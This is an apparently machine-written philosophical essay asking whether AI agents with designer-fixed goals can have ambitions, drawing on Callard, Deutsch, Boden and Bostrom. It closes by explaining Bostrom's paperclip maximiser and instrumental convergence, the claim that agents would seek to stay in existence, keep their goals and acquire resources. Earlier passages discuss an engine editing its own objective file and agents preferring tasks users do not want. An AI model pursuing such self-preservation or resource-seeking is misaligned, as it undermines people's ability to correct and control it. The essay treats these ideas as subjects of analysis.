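# Can artificial agents that do not choose their own goals have ambitions?

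## What ambition is, and how machines come to have goals

Ambition is the sustained pursuit of a success that is large or difficult for the person or agent pursuing it. A swimmer who trains for years to reach the Olympic team has an ambition, and so does a junior clerk who intends to run the firm. Most writing about ambition is about humans, who can adopt, change or drop their goals.

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to bring about some result, which a person has usually chosen beforehand. A welding robot repeats the weld that an engineer programmed. A chess program may outplay every human, but its designers chose winning as its goal. Some people conclude that such systems cannot have ambitions, because ambition requires the freedom to choose one's goals. Others think that steadily pursuing a large goal is enough, that a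 sufficiently general intelligence would revise the goal it was given, or that a machine's goals always belong to the people who built it. The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about what ambition is.

### From honour to projects

Philosophers have seldom given ambition more than a few paragraphs, according to Glen Pettigrove's *Ambitions* (2007), which lists Plato, Aristotle, Seneca, Aquinas, Machiavelli, Locke and Rousseau among those who discussed it. Pettigrove notes that nobody wins an election without ambition, yet several of these philosophers thought it a grave threat to political security.

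Older writers took honour to be the object of ambition. In *Book 4* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that we blame the ambitious man for wanting more honour than is right, or for wanting it from the wrong sources, yet sometimes praise him as manly. We also blame the unambitious man for not wanting honour even for noble reasons. Aristotle limits this trait to middling honours and treats magnanimity as the virtue concerned with great ones. Aquinas similarly argues in *Of Ambition* that a measured desire for honour encourages people to do good, while an inordinate one can make a man stop caring how he obtains it. Plato viewed ambition less favourably. Neel Burton (2024), in *The Psychology and Philosophy of Ambition*, recalls that the good people of the *Republic* have no ambition and avoid office, so Plato proposes a penalty for refusing to rule.

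If ambition is simply the love of honour, an artificial agent must care about esteem to have ambitions, and nothing in the workings of a welding robot corresponds to caring about esteem.

Current usage is wider. In *The Ambitious Personality*, Keith Campbell describes ambition as striving toward difficult and meaningful attainment. He separates it from grandiose narcissism, whose ultimate goal is other people's admiration, and from achievement striving, which concerns diligence, mastery and doing tasks well. Many machines do their tasks well, but by Campbell's distinction that alone would not make them ambitious, since he ties ambition to a person's identity and purpose.

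### Where ambitions come from

Pettigrove returned to ambition in *Ambition, love, and happiness* (2020) and again in *What Virtue Adds to Value* (2022), which uses it as a counterexample to the proportionality principle. This principle holds that our attitudes and actions should match the value of whatever they respond to. In the philosopher Thomas Hurka's version, if one thing is *n* times as good in itself as another, we should love it exactly *n* times as intensely. Applied to ambition, the principle would require us to survey the available goals, measure their worth and devote ourselves accordingly.

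People do not do this, and Pettigrove thinks they have no duty to. He argues that a person's projects typically arise from a combination of her abilities, her opportunities and what captures her interest. To be interested in something, she must see some good in it, but she need not think it the best thing available, or even very important. His example is Joan, who as a student falls in love with the legend of King Arthur and spends thirty years becoming an authority on medieval Welsh literature. When she retires, her colleagues praise her passion and dedication without first checking whether a worthier career was open to her.

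A defender of proportionality can reply that enthusiasm is useful, because an excited scholar of Welsh achieves more than a bored engineer would. Pettigrove grants that this is sometimes true. But many people could have followed any of several talents with energy and success, and we still do not expect them to show that they picked the most valuable. Picking it would also be difficult in practice, because only a profession's practitioners can appreciate many of its goods, and nobody has time to train in every profession before choosing.

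The argument relies heavily on what common sense praises, and a determined opponent could say that common sense is too lenient. Pettigrove himself holds that a goal must have some minimum worth to be fitting, so someone who devotes his life to amassing the world's largest ball of twine has gone wrong. But when two equally able flatmates choose different goals above that minimum, one philosophy and the other engineering, they do so because of what each notices and cares about and how each goes about things, not because of the value of the goals.

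Two of Pettigrove's three sources are easy to find in artificial agents. A machine has abilities, and its situation gives it opportunities. It is harder to tell whether anything in the machine amounts to interest, or whether its designers' interest fills that role instead.

### Having an ambition and being ambitious

A person can have an ambition without being ambitious. Joan's love of her subject would count as an ambition even if she had never wanted anything else so badly. Someone who trains for ten years to climb one mountain, climbs it and then takes up gardening also had an ambition. Being ambitious is a character trait. Burton describes a person with this trait as setting a new goal after each success and continuing to strive in adversity.

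Paul Millerd describes ambition in Pathless Path's *Are you ambitious or aspiring?* (2020). In his twenties he aimed for a top consulting firm and a prestigious business school. Each time he got in, the excitement wore off and he went looking for the next credential. The word "ambitious" describes this pattern, which stayed the same as his goals changed.

A single long pursuit could show that a machine has an ambition, but to show that the machine is ambitious, an observer would have to see what it does after it succeeds.

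### Ambition and aspiration

Millerd's newsletter reviews a book, *Aspiration*, that makes a sharper distinction. In its chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) studies people who work to acquire a value they do not yet fully hold. She calls this work aspiration. A student is an aspirant if she believes that music is valuable but gets little from it, and enrols in a music appreciation class to learn to love it. Her work involves struggling to stay interested and trying repeatedly to get it right before she knows what getting it right means.

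The ambitious person has no such difficulty. In a passage that Pathless Path quotes from the book, she aims at "a form of success whose value she is fully capable of grasping" before she achieves it. The usual objects of ambition are wealth, power and fame, because people can appreciate them without having them. A later chapter, *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, adds that ambitious agents change the world in large ways but do not learn, in doing so, why the change is worth making. In both descriptions, the ambitious person's grasp of what she is after does not change as she pursues it.

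The difference between ambition and aspiration does not depend on occupation, and one person can have both in the same field. A student who attends medical school to secure a stable career is not aspiring in Callard's sense, even if she comes out with new values, because she already understood her goal when she enrolled. Someone who joins a gym for the sake of health, hoping to acquire a taste for exercise, is not aspiring either, for the same reason. Callard calls this self-cultivation.

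Aspiration raises a problem about how anyone can give herself a new value, which Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows rationally from values the person already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to and has not created anything. If it has no rational connection to her old values, the change happened to her and she did not bring it about. Reflecting on her values does not solve the problem. A person may conclude that, given everything else she cares about, she ought to value political activism. This changes her opinion of what she should value, but she may still be indifferent to activism.

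In Callard's solution, the aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and lets that person's values determine whether her present efforts succeed, rather than judging that person by her present standards. She understands her future self imperfectly at first and better as she goes. This requires no backward causation, because her present desires and beliefs can still fully cause her actions.

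In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (2024), Ben Wolfson argues that Callard describes a real phenomenon but distorts it. Callard says that an aspirant partly grasps the value she seeks, but her detailed analysis leaves no room for that grasp, and the student becomes someone who takes no pleasure in music and bribes herself to sit through it. Wolfson instead describes a student who once heard something that absorbed her, or who noticed that her friends hear more in a piece than she does, and who wants to hear it too. On his account, this student knows why she is taking the class, so explaining her choice doesn't require a special theory of reasons that only her future self will fully possess.

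He also doubts one of Callard's tests for telling the two apart, which is that the aspirant depends on other people to assess her progress. A social climber who learns about wine to impress people also has to accept correction from experts. On Wolfson's account, the merely ambitious person does not really care about what she pursues, and wants it for some further purpose that she already understands. This is harsher than ordinary usage, and it would exclude Joan, who cared about medieval Welsh for its own sake.

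Wolfson thinks the impetus toward a new value comes from outside a person, from a performance, a friend or a teacher, because nobody can fall in love with something just by deciding to. If he is right, an outside origin cannot by itself prevent a goal from being a machine's own, since human goals would fail the same test. Whether a goal is the agent's own would have to depend on how the agent takes it up.

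### Five marks of ambition

Five marks can be drawn from these accounts, and they can be checked one at a time against an artificial agent.

- A goal. Every account requires one. Aristotle and Aquinas require that it be honour, while the recent writers leave its content open.
- Difficulty or scale. Campbell requires difficulty and Callard requires scale. Aristotle requires neither. Difficulty is relative to the agent: multiplying two ten-digit numbers is a feat for a person and trivial for a pocket calculator.
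- Persistence. Burton makes striving in adversity part of the trait. Callard implies something close to it when she says that ambition consumes much of an agent's effort.
- A higher aim after success. Only Burton's account of the ambitious character calls for a further goal, and a single ambition can do without one. The aim has to be higher as well as new, or else a robot that finishes one weld and starts an identical one would pass.
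- Ownership, meaning that the goal is the agent's own. Pettigrove comes nearest to requiring this, since he traces projects to what captures the agent's interest. Callard requires that the ambitious person grasp why success is worth having, which is a related demand and possibly a stricter one.

Ownership is the hardest of these to test. An observer can watch a system persist or measure how hard its task is, but judging whether a goal belongs to the agent requires a theory of what makes a goal one's own. Theories disagree about whether this depends on where the goal came from, whether the agent endorses it, or how it fits into the agent's life.

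### Three senses of "self-directed"

People often call a machine self-directed or autonomous, but they may mean different things. They may mean that it works without supervision, like a robot vacuum cleaner that runs while its owner is out, though it does only what its makers intended. Or they may mean that it chooses its means, like a navigation program that is given a destination and works out the route. In the strict sense, a self-directed agent chooses its ends, the things it is trying to achieve.

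An agent can choose its goals, choose its methods, work unsupervised or work without help, and can do any of these without the others. An apprentice who chose her trade may work under her master's supervision all day, with little say over her methods. Callard's aspirants rely on parents, teachers and friends, but Callard still describes what they do as self-directed value-acquisition, because helpers assist the aspirant's own activity and do not replace it. Conversely, long hours of unsupervised work are weak evidence that a machine chooses its goals. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig reserves the term "full autonomy" for the capacity to decide one's own final goal.

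### Four machines and their goals

A welding robot on a car assembly line stores a path as a list of joint positions. Many times a second, a controller compares the arm's actual position with its target position and drives the motors to reduce the difference. The robot has a goal in the sense that it corrects itself toward a target. But the goal of making a sound car body is only the manufacturer's, because nothing inside the robot represents a car. The robot would follow the path just as exactly with no car there, unless a sensor stopped it.

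A chess engine that learns does represent outcomes. Its designers give it a fixed objective, a measure of success that it cannot alter while it learns or acts, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A utility function is a rule like this one, which gives every possible outcome a number that an agent uses to rank its options. Because the engine cannot be sure how a game will end, it weights each number by the probability of that outcome. The expected utility of a move *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*).

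Suppose an engine's designers score a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. One move leads to a win half the time, a draw 30% of the time and a loss 20% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.15, or 0.65. A more cautious move leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 55% and a loss 5%, which comes to 0.675, so the engine plays that one. If the designers had scored a draw as 0, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.4, and the engine would play the riskier move. Its skill and its estimates are the same in both cases, so the change in its play comes from the scores its designers assigned.

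Winning is the engine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The difference shows when the engine gives up its own queen to win the game. An engine can discover instrumental goals that its designers never thought of, while its final goal stays as they set it.

This picture of action has a long history outside computing. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the usual philosophical model, in which an agent starts with a set of beliefs and desires and works out what follows from them. The review notes that this model fits well with classical decision theory. Aspiration is hard to fit into this model because the aspirant does not yet have her most important desire.

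A utility function does not have to reflect real worth. Designers could write one that gives its highest number to Pettigrove's ball of twine. The existence of a utility function also does not prove much about the agent, since an observer can always invent one that fits its behavior. For example, a function that gives 1 to following the stored path and 0 to everything else describes the welding robot.

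Reward is different from utility, although people often confuse them. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training artificial agents, reward is a number that the system receives after it acts. The engine plays a game, the training program gives it 1, ½ or 0, and a learning rule adjusts the engine's internal settings to make moves that led to high reward more likely. When rewards arrive during the task, the learning rule usually works toward a high total, often giving later rewards less weight. The designers therefore know exactly what they rewarded, but they may not know what the trained system pursues. An agent that always found its reward at the right-hand end of a maze may have learned to seek the reward or just to go right. To find out which, the designers would have to test it in a maze with the reward on the left.

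Other learning systems set their own targets. A simulated robot arm at a table with some blocks might pick a target, such as putting the red block on the blue one, attempt it, check the result and pick another, favouring targets it has lately been getting better at. Researchers call such a system an autotelic agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Its reward depends on its current target as well as on what happens, so the same arrangement of blocks can count as success in one trial and failure in the next. Learning of this kind is open-ended when it keeps producing new tasks or skills with no set end point. The arm chooses each target by a rule its designers wrote, and it is disputable whether the targets are new ends or only practice for an end it already had.

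In self-modification, an agent changes its own program, which may alter how it acts, how it learns or even its objective. A chess engine with access to the file that holds its three numbers could raise the value of a draw, or make losing worth 1. It is unclear what could count as a reason for the edit, which is Strawson's problem again. If the engine makes the edit because it scores better under the present numbers, the new objective serves the old one. The engine could also end up with a different objective because a fault altered the file, but then it did not give itself that objective. Callard's solution requires an agent who already has some sense, however partial, that the new value is worth having, and it is not obvious that three numbers in a file provide that sense.

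## The view that ambition requires the creativity to choose one's own ends

On one view, an agent can have an ambition only if it can think up ends, compare them and reject the ones it finds inadequate. A machine with a fixed objective cannot do this with its own objective. A chess engine that could edit its objective would also lack ambitions on this view, because it would have no reason to make the edit.

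The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, makes much of the case for this view in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and then looking for faults in them.

### Chess engines and thinking beings

Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, which a chess engine searches for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too large to search completely. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design for a chess program in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to that "immutable goal". The engine selects moves only for their effect on the result, and this restriction is why it plays well.

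Deutsch contrasts the engine with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think as people do. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to. It could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation, or it could invent a new game. It might get better at chess because it enjoyed playing, or bring in ideas from its other interests. It could also refuse to show that it could do any of this.

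Deutsch thinks programmers could not produce such a machine by giving an engine a broader goal. He agrees that a person's quest for understanding is a kind of search, through a space of ideas too large to search completely, but he denies that it has a predetermined objective. Popper held that there is no criterion of truth, meaning no test that certifies an explanation as true or even probably true. A program looking for explanations therefore has no fixed score to maximise. The space also contains objectives, which Deutsch writes are "ideas like any others", and a thinker creates and improves them as part of the search. He concludes that anyone who wants to build an AGI will have to give up the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

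This last step goes further than Popper's point supports. A medical researcher has no criterion of truth either, yet she can spend her career trying to cure one disease and revise every theory she holds without reconsidering that aim. To rule out a thinker with a fixed final goal, Deutsch needs to show that protecting one goal from criticism damages the rest of the agent's thinking.

Deutsch's evidence for this is historical. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of innovation but produced almost none, because their societies trained children to be unable to depart from tradition. Everyone wanted the same thing, to avoid the punishments and get the rewards, and adults had in effect been "reduced to AIs". He expects that an AGI project that went wrong would similarly produce a machine that stagnated when it met unexpected problems, rather than one that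 turned the planet into paper clips, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example. But the prehistoric record consists mostly of tools and bones, which show that change was slow but give little evidence of why. Deutsch mentions one rival explanation, that small populations innovate less, and answers that ancient Athens outdid far larger populations elsewhere. That shows that culture matters, but not that suppressed criticism explains slow change throughout prehistory.

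### The step from thinking to ambition

Deutsch's essay is about thinking and general intelligence, and he does not claim in it that machines lack ambition. Anyone who wants that conclusion has to infer it, roughly as follows:

1. An ambition must be the agent's own goal.
2. A goal is the agent's own only if the agent could have thought of alternatives, criticised the goal and given it up.
3. A machine with a fixed objective cannot do this with its objective.
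4. Therefore a machine with a fixed objective has no ambitions.

The first premise is the mark of ownership. Deutsch argues for the third premise but not for the second, the missing premise, because he is explaining what thinking requires, not what makes a goal someone's own.

The premise has to say "could have" because many people never surveyed the alternatives to their ambitions. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Naval, Deutsch recalls that adults treated Mozart horribly as a child and made him perform for money, yet he learned music better than anyone else of his day. Mozart, one of Deutsch's own examples, did not survey the alternatives before pursuing music. If having an ambition required that, Mozart would not have had one, and neither would Joan, the scholar who fell in love with the legend of King Arthur.

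Deutsch's account of influence fits the weaker wording. He imagines someone who watches a documentary about the physicist Michael Faraday and resolves to be like him. Deutsch says the viewer created this effect, because a million other people saw the same programme and it affected them differently or not at all. An end can therefore come from outside the agent and still be the agent's own, as Wolfson's account of music students also suggests.

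Even the weaker premise has some odd results. A man in one of Deutsch's static societies might scheme for forty years to rise from the bottom of the tribal hierarchy to the top, with an upbringing that has left him unable to imagine wanting anything else. The premise implies that he has no ambition, but most people would call him extremely ambitious, and Aristotle, who thought ambition seeks honour, would have agreed. A defender could reply that the man still had the potential to question his goal, since Deutsch regards such people as fully human in their mental potential. But if potential that an agent cannot use is enough, a machine capable of thought would also meet the requirement, even after its designers had fixed its objective. The premise seems to describe free or reflective ambition better than ambition in general.

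The view is also hard to reconcile with persistence. An agent that keeps improving its objectives might never pursue one for long enough to have an ambition. In Callard's terms, Deutsch's thinker looks more like an aspirant than an ambitious person, because its ends change as it learns, whereas an ambitious person understands from the start why success is worth having. On this view, an ambitious agent would need to be able to drop its goal but still keep it for a long time.

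### Altman's test

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch's later reply to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In the test, a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" and does not mechanically turn them into actions.

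Altman's version of the test leaves the choice of problem to the machine, which avoids a difficulty that Deutsch had raised in his essay. Deutsch asked his readers to imagine a school that taught disobedience and set an exam in it at the end of term. A pupil who sat the exam and passed would have done as she was told. Similarly, assigning a machine an end and scoring the result cannot show whether it chooses its own ends.

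However, the machine's explanation would have to be true. A language model is trained on many scientists' accounts of why they took up their problems, so it could write a similar one about quantum gravity even if a user had assigned it that problem. An examiner would need to see what instructions the model received, what other problems it considered and what made it drop them.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

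"Creativity" covers several abilities, and only some of them involve ends. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as coming up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes three kinds, which *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) applies to current AI systems. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a conceptual space, which is the set of rules and styles that determines what is possible in a field. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think of things that were previously inconceivable.

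A welding robot that repeats a stored path shows none of Boden's three kinds of creativity. A chess engine shows exploratory creativity, because it finds strong moves within the rules that nobody has played. The simulated arm that sets its own targets both combines and explores, since a target such as "put the red block on the blue one" is a new arrangement of objects and actions that its designers supplied. The engine that edits its own objective is the hardest to classify. Changing what counts as winning changes the space of possibilities, but Boden also requires the new idea to be valuable, and a random file error could produce the same edit.

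In Boden's scheme, Deutsch's example of playing the most interesting continuation is exploratory and inventing a new game may be transformational, but refusing to play has no place, because it need not produce an idea that anyone would find new or surprising. Boden classifies ideas, whereas Deutsch is concerned with whether the agent could have wanted something else. Someone can be creative in Boden's sense without choosing the end, as a mathematician might transform her field while solving a problem her employer assigned. Someone can also choose an end without surprising anybody, for example by weighing up the alternatives and joining the family firm.

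Deutsch would probably dispute the second case, because he uses "creativity" more broadly. In the Naval interview he says that all learning is a creative act by the learner. He also says that people who call creativity "just" a mixing of old ideas are wrong only about the word "just". Evolution works by variation and selection, yet the pterodactyl's ability to fly existed nowhere in its ancestors. In this broad sense, adopting the family trade for one's own reasons is also creative, and the view requires only that an agent be able to assess its ends.

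### Creative products and creative processes

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish functionalist creativity, which an observer can judge from the output alone, from ontological creativity, which depends on the process, the social setting and the person behind the output. Both concepts are needed because people find seashells, for example, new, surprising and valuable, even though no agent set out to make them.

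By the first standard, the two researchers consider agents built on large language models to have combinational and exploratory creativity already. One of their examples is GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that derived a new formula in theoretical physics after it found a pattern in expressions it had simplified. They deny that such agents reach transformational creativity. A language model predicts what text is likely to come next, given what people have written, so they expect it to fill gaps in existing ways of thinking rather than go beyond them. But they allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns, and they note that developers commonly train these models further by rewarding properties such as correctness. The limit on transformational creativity may therefore not apply to the most important systems.

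Their second standard bears more directly on ambition. They find that current agents lack three things that a creative process needs: intrinsic motivation, because they work only on inputs from outside; continual learning, because an episode does not change the underlying model; and intentions and a personality of their own. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite research suggesting that people work more creatively on problems they have discovered than on problems they are given. They also quote Einstein and Infeld's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

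Engineers can give a learning system a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, and they often call this intrinsic motivation. Franceschelli and Musolesi regard it as an approximation of intrinsic motivation in people, which means finding the task itself interesting, or even reframing it to make it more enjoyable. They add that an agent with authentic intrinsic motivation might prefer enjoyable but useless tasks to the ones its users want done.

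### Mathematics in 2026

Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which provide a harder test of what machines can create. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the best-documented trial, which used 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. AI systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each system got one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help.

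A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. One solution confirmed a conjecture about prime numbers. Astra proved that if you add the members of any set of *n* whole numbers in pairs, the number of different primes that divide the sums must outgrow any fixed multiple of log *n* as *n* grows. The other refuted a conjecture about networks. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours to keep linked points different, even if every finite piece came extremely close to needing only two. Astra showed that if the pieces come close enough to needing two, three colours are enough for the whole network.

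With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, at 18, and later called perhaps his first serious problem.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 problems from the 652 that were still open. He looked for difficult problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He says that the choice was personal and that another mathematician would have drawn up a different list. Bloom is fond of Sidon sets (collections of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so seven of the problems concern them. In Pettigrove's terms, Bloom supplied the interest and Astra the ability. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability "to solve problems,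 not to find them".

By 29 October 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's tracking page for its benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by humans or machines. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372 of them, of which it claimed to have solved 63% in full. Only 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single agent given a single prompt had produced almost every result. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much direction the other prompts contained.

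On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked with Anthropic's model, Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he set the initial approach, which combined two ideas already present in a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. A person therefore chose the problem and the initial approach, although Claude's part in the proof was very large.

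These results show that machines can create something new rather than only repeat what people have written. Nobody had solved the 68 problems when Bloom selected them, so Astra had no solution to copy. It is less certain how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a significant idea. It is also unsettled whether any of the results is transformational in Boden's sense. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof.

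These projects don't refute Deutsch's main claim, because people set the objective in each one. The models did set goals of their own along the way. A long proof needs intermediate statements, and Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover such statements than to prove them. But the models chose these statements as steps toward the final proof, so proving them was an instrumental goal.

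The results do count against one of Deutsch's supporting claims, that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes her worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. Astra had a very narrow goal, since only a verified proof or disproof counted, and it still overcame difficulties that had stopped mathematicians for decades.

Deutsch could answer that mathematics is a special case, because Lean gives the system a mechanical test of success and no such test exists for explanations, which he was writing about. That is reasonable, but it limits his claim to fields where machines cannot check success. Even in mathematics, a person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant and whether it was worth proving. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's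 paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean proof and found that the two did not correspond.

### The regress objection

Suppose someone is deciding whether to become a surgeon or a cellist. If she has no standard for comparing them, she might as well toss a coin. If she has one, such as usefulness to other people, she either got it from her genes and upbringing or chose it. If she chose it, she must have used another standard, which she also either received or chose. She cannot have made infinitely many choices, so the chain must end in a standard she did not choose. So nobody chooses their most basic ends, and it is unfair to demand that machines do.

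This resembles Strawson's problem. Callard answers that problem by letting the future self set the standard. Deutsch does not discuss the regress in his essay, but Popper's theory of knowledge suggests a different answer.

Philosophers have long worried about a similar regress among beliefs, in which each belief needs another to justify it. Popper replied that beliefs do not need foundations. People start from guesses, including inborn ones, and keep them as long as they survive criticism. The same can hold for ends. A person's initial standards are her first guesses, and she can use some of them to criticise others. Deutsch similarly tells Naval that babies have inborn behaviours and change them in solving their problems.

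A girl might take up chess to beat her brother. After a year she wins easily, but she notices that she would rather replay a strange game she lost than any of her victories, so she decides she wants interesting positions. Then she tries friendly games in which nobody cares about the result, finds them dull, and looks instead for opponents who will fight hard over strange positions. Each time, she revises her goal in light of something else she cares about, first her interest in strange games and then her liking for a real contest, without needing a higher standard that is safe from criticism.

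This answers the regress argument's claim that every choice must rest on some permanently fixed standard. But it does not make the girl the ultimate source of her ends, because her later wants grew out of her earlier ones and what happened to her. Deutsch accepts this when he says that an AGI could be a fully deterministic program.

The analogy with science is also weaker than it looks. An experiment can count against a theory regardless of what the scientist wants to be true, but the girl's reason against easy wins was her own boredom, which she did not choose. She could overrule it, for instance by drilling endgames, but only for the sake of something else she cared about. So she can question any one of her cares, but only if she starts with several that can conflict.

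A chess engine does not meet this condition. It may drop the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns if the rule loses games, but losing games can never give it a reason to drop the goal of winning. It evaluates its methods by that fixed goal. Letting it change the goal would not help, because the engine has no other standard for evaluating the goal.

The reply would apply equally well to a machine that had several ends, could use each to criticise the others and kept the resulting changes. Deutsch can hardly object, since he holds that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Language-model agents fall between this machine and the engine. They can write a sensible criticism of a task, but if Franceschelli and Musolesi are right that experience leaves the underlying model unchanged, the criticism can affect what the model pursues later only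 through stored notes that the same model reads. Franceschelli and Musolesi also point out that an agent cannot refuse to generate a response. This point is weaker, because a written refusal is a response, and people cannot stop having thoughts either.

Training a machine on a fixed objective does not show that it cannot choose its own ends. Deutsch wants programmers to abandon such objectives, but natural selection favours only the spread of genes, and it produced people who can question their ends. He objects that evolving an AGI in a simulated world would cause vast suffering and might produce another static culture, but he does not say that it would fail. If his Popperian answer to the regress is sound, a goal that designers assigned could become a machine's own, provided the machine could find fault with it and give it up.

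## The view that a fixed final goal is enough for ambition

People often have ambitions they never chose. A girl whose parents raise her to win back the family's farm may work toward that for forty years without asking whether she wants it, and her neighbours will still call it her ambition. Some people conclude that an agent can have an ambition without having chosen its goal or being able to change it, so long as the goal is large or hard to reach and the agent keeps pursuing it.

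The usual test case is an imaginary AI called the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. In the best-known version of the story, it becomes far more capable than any human and converts everything into paperclips.

### Can a machine grasp the value of success?

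Callard defines an ambitious person as someone who pursues a success whose value she can fully grasp before she achieves it. This definition doesn't require the person to have chosen the goal, and it even suits a goal that never changes. In another passage that Pathless Path quotes, Callard warns that ambition "does not expand his value horizons" and can trap a person in a poor appreciation of what is worth having. A paperclip maximiser would be an extreme case of this.

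The difficulty is the word "grasp". If it means only that the agent can tell success from failure and rank one above the other, then the chess engine grasps the value of success better than any human champion. Before its first move, it already stores the values 1, ½ and 0 for a win, a draw and a loss, and it has nothing more to learn about what winning is worth.

That standard seems too easy to meet. A student can learn from a textbook that one symphony is greater than another without appreciating either. A more demanding standard is that the agent should know what success is worth compared with everything else it might gain or lose. The engine fails this standard because it can weigh a win against a draw, but it represents nothing outside the board and so cannot weigh winning against anything else. The maximiser would pass, because it could value every steel mill, every hour and every risk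 in paperclips. It could also explain why people want paperclips, although this would have no bearing on why it makes them.

One might also require the agent to see what is good about success. If an engineer asked the maximiser why paperclips are worth having, it could truthfully answer only that it ranks outcomes by them. But people can also run out of reasons, as when a man who craves fame can say only that he wants strangers to know his name. He can still imagine the applause and enjoy it. Whether a machine could have any such experience is an open question about consciousness, and Callard's definition doesn't settle whether such enjoyment is part of grasping a value. Her requirement excludes the chess engine on all but the weakest reading, but whether it excludes the maximiser depends on how much feeling one thinks appreciating value involves.

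### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. On this view, a highly intelligent agent could care only about paperclips, even though that may seem incredible.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would always choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. But the thesis concerns only intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and the man could plan very cleverly around his preference, for instance by booking all his dental surgery for Tuesdays.

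The thesis draws support from David Hume's theory that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact about human welfare and remain unmoved. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or an agent might become highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs.

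Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, but he defends a narrower version. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. Armstrong sets such cases aside and argues that anyone who denies the rest must believe there is some goal that no efficient program could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. Stranger still, they must believe that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve that goal either. Yet if some powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people made paperclips, they would surely organise themselves and make a great many.

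This is a good argument that such agents could exist, although the threatened society would be making paperclips to survive, not because it valued them. It doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent, and Bostrom acknowledges that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal may be hard in practice. But the question of ambition only requires that such agents be possible, and an agent's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it would find a fixed goal unworthy of it.

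### How a fixed goal leads to wider striving

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims would help an agent reach almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

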